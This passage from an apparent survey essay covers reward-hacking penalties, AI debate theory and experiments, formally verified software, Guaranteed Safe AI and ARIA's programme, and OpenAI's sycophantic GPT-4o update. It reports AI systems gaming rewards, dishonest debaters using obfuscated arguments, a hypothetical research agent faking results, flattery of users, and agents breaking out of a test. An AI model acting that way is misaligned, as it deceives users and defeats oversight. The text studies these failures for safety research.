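Optimising the proxy did worse than the base policy every time without a penalty, but better every time with the new penalty. The gain was large for diabetes, where the usual penalty didn't help, but small for the pandemic, where the result was still far below that of training on the true reward. For the chatbot, the advantage over the usual penalty was smaller than the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on the "true" reward, because they had found that a policy could exploit that reward model too with enough optimisation.

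The impossibility theorem of Skalse and colleagues still holds, but Laidlaw and colleagues found a method by requiring less. The optimised policy only has to do at least as well as the base policy, and the proxy only has to be informative about ordinary behaviour. Correlation was the wrong measure for the secure telephone line, where any dependence could reveal the message. It suits this problem better because the aim is a high average reward, and the proof needs only the means, variances and correlation of the two rewards under the base policy. Others have built on the definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected reward functions aren't hackable in this sense.

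A designer may still be unable to meet the method's requirements. The base policy must already be acceptable, since the guarantee only compares the result with it. The theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement, and it doesn't apply to a policy that does things the base policy never does. The right strength for the penalty depends on r, which nobody can calculate without some measurements of the true reward. In the experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues could compare penalty strengths by the true reward each produced, although they found that the new penalty worked over a fairly wide range of strengths.

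Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) considered the original guarantee weak against the worst case. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, they trained the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. In the example with r = 0.8 and χ² = 2, this raises the guaranteed improvement only from 0.19 to 0.20 standard deviations, but their policies had better worst-case results than the earlier method in every environment they tested. Designers still have to choose r, and the true reward can be arbitrarily bad in situations that the base policy never reaches.

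Estimating r for a chatbot means asking people to judge a sample of its ordinary answers. If they have only a few minutes for each, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the estimate will reflect how well the proxy predicts their approval, and they may approve of wrong answers.

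## Debate between AI systems: a model revised after experiments with people

A person with only a few minutes to judge an answer may approve a wrong one because nobody points out its mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a second AI system point them out. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge, who may know far less than either system, decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only one side can win, so each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

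Researchers have since revised the theory of debate several times. The most important revision came after people debated each other in experiments and found a way to cheat.

### A weak judge and two perfect debaters

To prove a theorem about debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. The number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its cube. They showed that with optimal play, a debate before such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limited number of moves.

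Call the debaters Alice and Bob. Alice wins with optimal play if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\;H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1.$$

In words, she has an opening statement x₀ about the question q such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on until H decides in her favor. Computer scientists already knew that every problem in PSPACE can take this form, so the theorem follows almost immediately.

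Counting primes shows how a short debate can replace a huge calculation. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must also say how many are in each half. If she correctly says that 15 are in the lower half, she has to claim 11 in the upper half, which contains only 10. Her opponent, Bob, picks the upper half, and Alice must divide it again. After at most seven halvings, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For numbers up to 2ⁿ, the debate takes n halvings.

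Optimal play means that both debaters always make the best possible move, so Bob has to know which half Alice has miscounted. The theorem doesn't account for how much computing he needs to find out, or for whether training would produce such debaters. Irving and colleagues called the results analogies and said that only experiments could show whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in a given setting. They also worried that people might reject a sound argument because it contradicts what they already believe.

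### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

"AI safety via debate" describes an experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from six randomly chosen pixels of the pen strokes, which it did with 59.4% accuracy. In the debate, an honest player named the true digit and a liar named a false one. They then took turns revealing pixels, six in all, and the judge decided which of the two digits fitted better. The honest player won for 88.9% of the images, even though it had to beat all nine possible lies to win an image. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy without a debate was 48.2%, and the honest player won for 85.2% of the images.

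The liar had to name a digit before the first move. Without this rule, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

The experiment shows that a weak judge can do much better when two opponents choose the evidence. But its design nearly guaranteed optimal play, so it couldn't test what happens when play isn't optimal. Irving and colleagues used a search program instead of trained players. The program chose each move after simulating 10,000 continuations, and it could consult the judge freely while doing so. The players also couldn't lie about a pixel.

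### What dishonest people did

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described tests in which people were both the debaters and the judges. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was more convenient. The new rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater who doesn't know which part of the argument the debate went on to examine.

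Dishonest debaters could also win by being overconfident. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead scored debaters by the logarithm of that probability. The dishonest debater then scores about 0.02 higher than the honest one when the claim is true and about 5.3 lower when it is false, which averages to about 0.09 lower.

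The researchers had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. In these, a dishonest debater defends a false answer with a long argument that contains a few false steps, and neither debater knows which ones. To build such an argument, the dishonest debater chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the sub-claim is true and supports her answer, then defends it with further sub-claims of the same kind.

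Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but he can only say that each step has a 0.1% chance of being the false one. A judge who checks ten steps at random will find nothing wrong 99% of the time. If an honest debater presents 1,000 true steps and a dishonest opponent insists that one is false, the judge will again find nothing wrong. She can't tell the two debates apart, so any rule that rejects the false argument will usually reject the sound one too.

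Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows one of these claims is false. If he could reliably tell which one, he could keep narrowing the range until he had factored the number.

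A judge might learn to distrust this particular argument, because testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. Barnes and Christiano found no comparable clue in physics. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct this kind of argument for every physics question they had been studying.

### Why the first model couldn't show the problem

The RSA argument has the same structure as the prime-counting debate. But in the 2018 model Bob has unlimited computing power, so he factors the number and picks the right half. Any debater in that model who knows a flaw exists can also find it. The model can't represent two debaters who both know an argument is wrong but can't say where, so nobody could have found the problem by proving more theorems about the model. Barnes and Christiano had themselves extended the 2018 theorem to a larger class of problems by adding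 cross-examination, and their proof also relied on the debaters having unlimited computing power.

Researchers knew the assumption was false. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that optimal play might require too much computing. The experiments showed that this problem mattered in ordinary conversation as well as in cryptography.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people should trust an argument only if checking random steps would expose a flaw. Such an argument has to be fairly short, or robust enough to fail only when many of its steps are false. They believed many important decisions have no such argument behind them. An expert may rightly be 90% sure of something because of long experience, without being able to write out the reasons in steps a layperson can check.

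### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) adds a limit on computation to the model. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, and the judge needs much less. Alice writes out her entire argument, Bob points to a step he considers wrong, and a person judges that step. Bob has time to check every step, so he can find a false one and win even if Alice has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is, so a person could supervise the drafting of a long contract by reading a few sentences.

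This requires an argument that is short enough for an AI system to write out and simple enough for a person to check at every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why the two demands conflict. A system might reach its answer in 10,000 steps by using concepts that people lack. If a version that people can follow requires the cube of that number, it has a trillion steps.

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) similarly objects that the model excludes tasks a system can do efficiently but can't explain in a transcript of polynomial length. He also objects that it needs a correct and unbiased human judge. The model represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in one step. One version allows the answers to vary at random. But the model defines the right conclusion by the oracle's answers, so if people share a bias,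 the biased conclusion counts as correct. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras formalised one of their main theorems in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Checking the proof guards against errors of inference, but doesn't test whether people judge as the oracle does.

### Estimating where the flaw is

To avoid writing everything out, the debaters have to go back to dividing a claim into parts and following one of them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives rules under which Bob doesn't have to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into q sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right and loses if she is wrong. In the last round, a person's judgement reveals the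 error. In earlier rounds, the rules compare Bob's estimate for a claim with his estimates for its parts.

Suppose Alice presents ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will most likely pick a true one, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If the next round goes the same way, his error shrinks to 0.01. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw she can't find.

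But Bob can use the same tactic against an honest argument. Suppose Alice's claim is true and depends on 100 sub-claims that are all true. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 1% chance of being false. By his estimates her claim is certainly false, but his estimate for each sub-claim is off by only one percentage point.

The theory therefore assumes that Alice can find a stable way to divide her claim. Suppose each sub-claim's answer changes with probability at most ε. A division is ρ-stable if, for every such ε,

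$$P(\text{the conclusion changes})\leq\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

In the example with 100 sub-claims, ρ is 100, which is bad. Suppose Alice instead claims that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of the studies do. Her claim would be false only if at least a quarter of those studies, or one sixth of the total, had found otherwise, so ρ is only 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should be suspicious of arguments that depend on many uncertain judgements all being right.

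The first preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses the separate probability of each sub-claim instead.

The corrected theorem is still demanding. Alice must also know the right answer to every sub-claim that might arise. If ρ is 4 and the debate has three levels, the theorem guarantees that she answers more than 95% of questions correctly only if these conditions fail on no more than about 4 questions in 100,000. The bound on the computing Bob needs grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

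The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody has. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training would produce him.

### The best possible rules for a black-box judge

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced these rules with simpler ones. Alice divides her claim into parts and states an answer for each. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, she loses. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with probabilities from a standard calculation, and the debate continues on that part.

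Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support her, but most don't. Then at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 are lies, and Bob will pick a lie at least a quarter of the time. Over three levels of this kind, he catches her with probability at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. If they repeat the debate 191 times, he has a 95% chance of catching her at least once. Checking everything would mean examining 99³ claims, or almost a million.

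If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single false one would overturn the conclusion, and she loses even if she is right.

The new rules work for the same problems as prover-estimator debate, but honesty is now each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. The earlier guarantee held only on average over questions, and with a Bob suited to a particular Alice. Li and colleagues also proved that if an argument has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, no rules that treat the judge as a black box can reliably detect a flaw with fewer than about ρᵈ human judgements. This makes precise Barnes and Christiano's conclusion from their tests that checking random parts works only for small or robust arguments.

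A second debater may not be necessary if the argument is robust, meaning that its result survives errors in a small fraction of the human judgements it relies on. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) criticise the assumption that the two systems are equally able and one is truthful. They prove that, with a robust argument, a single untrusted system can convince a judge who checks only a few of these judgements. Their method needs an exact description of the whole calculation in advance, whereas Alice can divide her claim as the debate proceeds.

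### Language models as debaters and judges

Once language models could argue fluently, researchers could test debate without human debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges questions about texts they couldn't read. Two language models that could read and quote the text argued for different answers. Language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time and people 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate.

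Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, used only language models as judges and added questions on mathematics, programming, logic and images. On every task, debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer assigned at random. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone on tasks where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results of this comparison were mixed on the other tasks.

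This difference matters because hidden information is a substitute for greater intelligence. In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested giving debaters facts that the judge lacks, since no available system was more intelligent than its judges. A quotation can supply missing facts, but it may not help a judge who has all the facts and can't follow the reasoning.

Language models may also be a poor substitute for human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models, on ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped people, especially those who were less confident. The weaker models gained much less in most settings, and in some they became less accurate. Researchers who test debate only on model judges may therefore underestimate how well it works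 with people. However, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that people's cognitive biases undermine the method.

Debate has also shown promise as a training method. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that it reduces reward hacking when an AI system provides the feedback in place of a person, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also reports a benefit. Li and colleagues mention an AI model for mathematics whose developers had one system criticise proofs and another criticise the criticisms. But mathematics is a favourable case because the answers are often checkable. The reward hacking paper leaves two problems to future work: tasks that cannot be checked automatically, where oversight would be most valuable, and judges that debaters can exploit.

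### A safety case built on debate

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has worked out what else would have to be true for debate to make a system safe. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate*, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate to make it honest and continues to train it while it is in use. Their argument has four premises:

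1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the game means that it is mostly honest.
3. It won't become much less honest while in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

Theorems mainly help support the second premise, and only if the judges are accurate and the arguments are stable, which people have to test. The first and third premises depend on what training does to a particular system, so only experiments and monitoring can support them. The fourth depends on the research itself. An agent that is right on 95% of questions could still give 50 false results in every 1,000, and a company would need to know whether a few errors chosen for maximum harm could ruin a project. Buhl and colleagues call their work a sketch and list open problems instead of claiming that the premises hold.

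### Whether the assumptions have only moved

Experiments with people showed which of the debate model's many false assumptions mattered, and theorists then replaced that assumption with conditions they could state exactly. The replacement is also safer. In the 2018 model, a false answer can win if the debaters lack the unlimited computing power the model assumes. Under the newer rules, Alice loses if she has no stable argument, even when she is right, so people lose a useful answer but don't accept a false one.

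Every version of debate since 2018 still assumes that a person, or an algorithm in a person's place, will settle the final small question correctly. If the judge gets it wrong, as the subjects who approved wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' study might, a false answer can still win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems that prover-estimator debate leaves open.

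How useful the safer rules will be depends on how often true answers have stable arguments, and the evidence from 2020 is discouraging. Barnes and Christiano found that the honest side's physics arguments could also be long, with many steps that all had to be right. One such argument had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side. Under the 2026 rules, an honest debater with such an argument would lose.

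## What happened in use: verified software and a chatbot trained on user approval

Researchers have mostly studied debate in theory and in experiments, whereas engineers have used formal verification for decades. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what it should. In *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) still found considerable disagreement about how practical it is.

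Verification starts with a specification, which states formally what the program must do and what it may assume about its surroundings, such as the network. The programmers then prove that the program meets the specification, and a program called the verifier checks every step of the proof. The proof ensures that the running program behaves as intended only if everything in the "trusted base" is correct, including the specification, the verifier, the operating system and the hardware.

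Suppose a programmer specifies a sorting program by requiring that its output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a verifier would correctly accept the proof. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A verifier can't detect that this requirement is missing, because it only checks the program against the specification.

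### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports a search for bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several computers hold copies of the same data and follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent. Such protocols are hard to program correctly. The researchers found no protocol bugs in more than eight months of searching, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere.

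Eleven of the bugs were in or around the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Chapar's algorithm, for example, assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. In one test, a user posted a request and a second user replied to it. A late duplicate of an older message then overwrote the request, so a third user saw the reply without the request. Verdi saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events but erased the old snapshot before it safely wrote the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data.

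Another of the 11 appeared in code that Verdi's developers had verified. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the server helping it catch up ran out of stack memory while listing the missed requests, and crashed. The proof about the listing function was correct, but it didn't cover memory use.

Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the program did. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the protection against duplicates, and the program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed a counter to reach any value after a single operation. IronFleet's developers didn't consider this a bug, because they interpreted the standard they were aiming for differently. An application that relied on the stricter interpretation could still go wrong.

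The other specification bug was in a Chapar test program for sharing photos. If a user could see a post announcing a photo, the program was supposed to check that the photo was there too. Instead it checked for the post again, so the check could never fail.

The last three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build program checked only the number of errors in the verifier's report. If the prover (the component that searches for proofs) crashed, it found no errors, so the build program would have accepted any program. The version that the developers distributed did crash this way, because it included incompatible libraries.

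For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used, unverified systems. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers warned against comparing the totals, since these systems have many more features and users, and their bugs were found in a different way. Three verified prototypes are also a small sample. But the absence of protocol bugs in them after such a long search suggests that the proofs worked.

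### A compiler that random programs couldn't break

Yang, Chen and colleagues had already reported a similar pattern in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). A compiler translates the code people write into instructions for a processor. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, gave each one to several compilers, and compared what the translated programs did. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years, they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

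One of these compilers, CompCert, came with a proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues found six mistranslations in its front end, an early stage that the proof didn't cover. In one case, a program checked whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that is always 0 or 1. This is true, but the translated program treated it as false. This happens if a computer reads the two numbers as unsigned, because the 32-bit pattern for −1 then stands for 4,294,967,295.

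Another problem was that the formal model of the PowerPC processor left out the size limit on a number in one instruction. The number's 16-bit field can hold values from −32,768 to 32,767, but CompCert produced an instruction with −44,432 in that field. The developers had relied on a later tool to reject such values, and it did.

A compiler's middle stages rearrange a program to make it faster. Csmith found bugs in these stages in every compiler it tested except CompCert, whose developers had verified them. After CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end, Csmith found no further mistranslations in the version then under development, despite about six years of processor time.

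In both studies, the proofs held up for the properties they covered, and the failures came from unverified code, incomplete specifications and false assumptions about the surroundings. Fonseca and colleagues explain that verified parts do so well because an error gets through only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier has a gap that misses it, while a single mistake is enough in the unverified parts.

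The formal model in these cases didn't misdirect anyone's work, and it would mislead only a user who thought "verified" described the whole system. The remedy also takes fairly little work, because the faulty connecting parts usually contained only a few hundred lines of code. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these parts that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed the tests after finding the bugs, so the tests would probably catch a smaller share of new ones.

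### Proofs about the physical world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees of this kind for powerful AI systems. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theory of engineering helped to reduce the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Their proposal has three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
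- A **safety specification** states which of these effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The proposal requires much more than verifying a compiler does. CompCert's developers had to model a programming language and some processors, which people had designed and documented, whereas a world model for a medical assistant would have to cover the human body.

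Dalrymple and colleagues don't expect the model to predict everything. It can represent a person by a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier then has to prove safety for every behaviour in the set. Proving that a robot arm stops in time, whichever way a person moves, requires a limit on how fast people move but no theory of what they want. The drawback is that covering every behaviour makes the robot more cautious. If the set includes someone who deliberately dives under the arm, the robot may have to hardly move to be provably safe.

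The model may also be wrong, and the guarantee has to allow for that. Suppose there is at most a probability ε that the model is wrong at any one step. If the verifier proves that the system is safe for n steps according to the model, the system is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If ε is 0.1%, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000 steps, even though the proof is perfect in both cases. Somebody also has to estimate ε, which can't be derived from any proof about the model.

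Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by pointing out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The bugs in Chapar and Verdi show that this is a real advantage, because programmers can test an assumption once someone has written it down. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every plan the system might try. The attacker's predictions also needn't take a form that a verifier can use.

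They also acknowledge that the specification is hard to write. Nobody has a general formal definition of harm, and a measurable proxy could fail once a system optimises for it, as reward models did. They therefore want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further. They expect narrow specifications to come first, such as one requiring that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials.

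### Dickson's objections and the replies

Software engineers' usual experience with verification led Andrew Dickson to a much more pessimistic view. His *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has a proof of how any machine will behave in the physical world. Engineers verified the onboard software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they didn't prove that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

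Dickson thinks the AI threats people worry about most are far harder to model than a landing. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he says, one would have to simulate its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers could simulate one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also have to start from detailed measurements of a particular body. He doubts that AI will remove these obstacles in time, because systems at the level of human experts would face problems that those experts have worked on for decades.

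His last objection would apply even to a flawless proof. A buyer who receives a DNA synthesis machine with a proof of safety still has to know that the machine matches the one in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or secret changes. A user has no way to check this for a chatbot that runs on a company's servers.

Part of the disagreement is about what the proposal promises. Dickson describes its supporters as hoping for proofs that a system will never fail. Martinez Suñe pointed out in reply that the specification may allow a small probability of harm. Another critic of the post noted that Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested making DNA machines that can't produce certain known pathogens, which is much easier than predicting what an arbitrary sequence does to a body.

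Steve Omohundro, one of the proposal's co-authors, answered more directly. Like Steinhardt in the debate over self-modifying AI, he wrote that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. He would require a large neural network to deliver a proof that each output meets a specification, rather than try to verify the network itself. A simple gatekeeper would check the proof before letting the output affect anything. Checking a proof is easy, even if finding it takes enormous effort. Dalrymple and colleagues say a few hundred lines of code are enough for a checker, so people could inspect it thoroughly.

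Omohundro imagined a biosafety board drawing up a list of permitted sequences for the DNA machine. The gatekeeper would refuse everything else, so nobody would have to simulate a body. The proof would then show that the machine followed the list, but the safety of the list would depend on the board. If the board overlooked that somebody could join two permitted fragments into a dangerous sequence, the gatekeeper would let both through.

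A programmer who likes verified code raised the same difficulty for software. One can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, because that concerns the program's own behaviour. Specifying that the program never harms anything else is much harder. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database on the internet, and no specification can list bugs that nobody has found.

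In the same discussion, Omohundro said he aimed to protect infrastructure such as hardware and cryptography from attacks by AI. Another participant replied that a hostile system could build its own facilities outside the protected infrastructure, and Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem. Zac Hatfield-Dodds sees similar benefits and limits in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He broadly favours using AI to write verified software but doesn't accept it as a substitute for other work on AI safety. The two sides agree that proofs are valuable for well-defined digital systems, but disagree about how much of the danger from AI such systems can contain.

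### The British programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, backed the idea with £59 million and made Dalrymple director of the programme, Safeguarded AI. The programme included a common language and platform for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. In the second version of the programme's thesis, Ammann writes that the original aim was to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in business- and safety-critical fields.

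The programme had planned to fund a team to develop the AI capabilities that this way of working needs. Shortly before applications closed, its leaders decided to stop the selection. ARIA (2025) explained that they expected to choose no winner because, judging by the last four or five leading AI models, many of these capabilities seemed likely to arrive soon anyway. The programme put more effort into the language and platform instead.

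Nora Ammann has taken over from Dalrymple, and ARIA has moved the programme towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. It is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. According to ARIA, the targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It also has a rolling call for a few more projects, with quarterly reviews.

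Studies of compilers and distributed systems give reason to expect proofs to work in these fields. ARIA attributed its change of plan to the progress of AI models, so the change doesn't show that its leaders accepted Dickson's objections. But those objections apply much less to the new projects than they would to a model of the human body.

### When proofs become cheap

If AI systems can write proofs easily, people will have to focus more on what has been proved. Autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical or technical language into formal statements, can introduce mistakes that no later check will catch.

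Suppose a bank wants proof that no withdrawal can make an account's balance negative. An AI system translates this into Lean, a proof-checking program, and represents amounts of money as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement "balance minus withdrawal is at least zero" is therefore true for every withdrawal and has a valid one-line proof, even though a customer with £3 can still withdraw £5.

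Dalrymple and colleagues describe a way to train translators on the mathematical literature. One model translates a statement into a formal one, and another tries to prove it. If the proof succeeds, and the formal statement is as useful for proving other things as the original was, the system counts the translation as correct and learns from it. The second condition matters because the bank's statement would easily pass the first. In mathematics, a wrong lemma is often useless for proving later theorems. A specification for a bank or a power station usually isn't used to prove anything else, so this check is much weaker there.

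Even in widely used test problems, the formal version sometimes doesn't match the informal one. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh examined a collection of school competition problems used to measure AI provers. Earlier work had reported success rates of up to 97% for translating the problems into Lean and 69% for proving them. If the two steps were independent, a system that did both should succeed on about 67% of the problems, but the best result was about 36%. The researchers traced much of the shortfall to the collection, where the two versions of more than half the problems didn't match.

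The question now affects research mathematics too. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unpublished model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many with proofs in Lean. It warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. If a result has a Lean proof, readers don't have to follow the argument, but they still have to check that the final statement and every definition it uses mean what the manuscript claims. The statement and definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, but checking them takes someone who knows both the subject and Lean.

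People can also test a specification before relying on it. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that damages a program at random and looks for versions that still pass verification. On three IronFleet functions, the tool took an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts respectively to find a version that still passed but no longer guarded against duplicate requests. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could look for cases where two proposed specifications give different results, and people could then decide which result they meant. Either method would help with the bank's statement, but a person would still have to recognise that a result was wrong.

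### A chatbot that agreed too much

Most AI products have no formal specification, and developers train them on signals of what people like. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered its chatbot ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

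In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

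A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 4 and 9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the candid answer scores 7.6 and the flattering one 6.3. If its weight falls to 60%, the scores are 6.4 and 7.2, and training favours flattery. The ranking changes when the weight falls below about 71%, so a developer could make several small changes above that point without changing which answer wins.

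OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automatic evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for it. The company released the update because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

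The trial was a poor check on the new signal because both measured much the same thing. If people like being flattered, they will press thumbs-up and also prefer the flattering model in a trial. The expert testers were the only source of evidence in OpenAI's account that didn't depend on users' approval or an existing metric, and the company gave their doubts less weight because they weren't expressed as numbers.

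OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, then restored the previous version. It promised to add evaluations for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try updates early and comment on them. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour would block a release even if the measurements looked good. This last change addresses the decision that went wrong, whereas a new evaluation catches only a failure that people already know about. In a separate case, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reported in August 2026 that agents that broke out of a test seemed mainly driven to understand how it was scored.

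The GPT-4o episode is good evidence that optimising for approval can harm a real product, but weaker evidence about how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once, worked out the causes afterwards, and was explaining its own mistake. Outsiders can't repeat the training. Fonseca and colleagues could remove the protection against duplicates from IronFleet, run the verifier again and see exactly what was missing from the specification. The equivalent test for GPT-4o would be to train the same model with and without the users' ratings, but OpenAI's account contains no such comparison.

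## How research programmes have divided their effort between theory and engineering

A research group can't repeat ten years of work to find out whether it should have proved fewer theorems or written more software, so most of the evidence about such choices comes from researchers' written accounts of their own work. These accounts are fairly good evidence of why researchers made a choice, but poor evidence of what would have happened otherwise. They deserve less trust when the writer is looking for staff or donations, and more when the writer admits a failure.

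MIRI, whose researchers wrote the tiling agents paper, has left a long public record of how it has divided its effort between theory and engineering. It has changed direction several times and has usually explained why.

### Starting where the light is better

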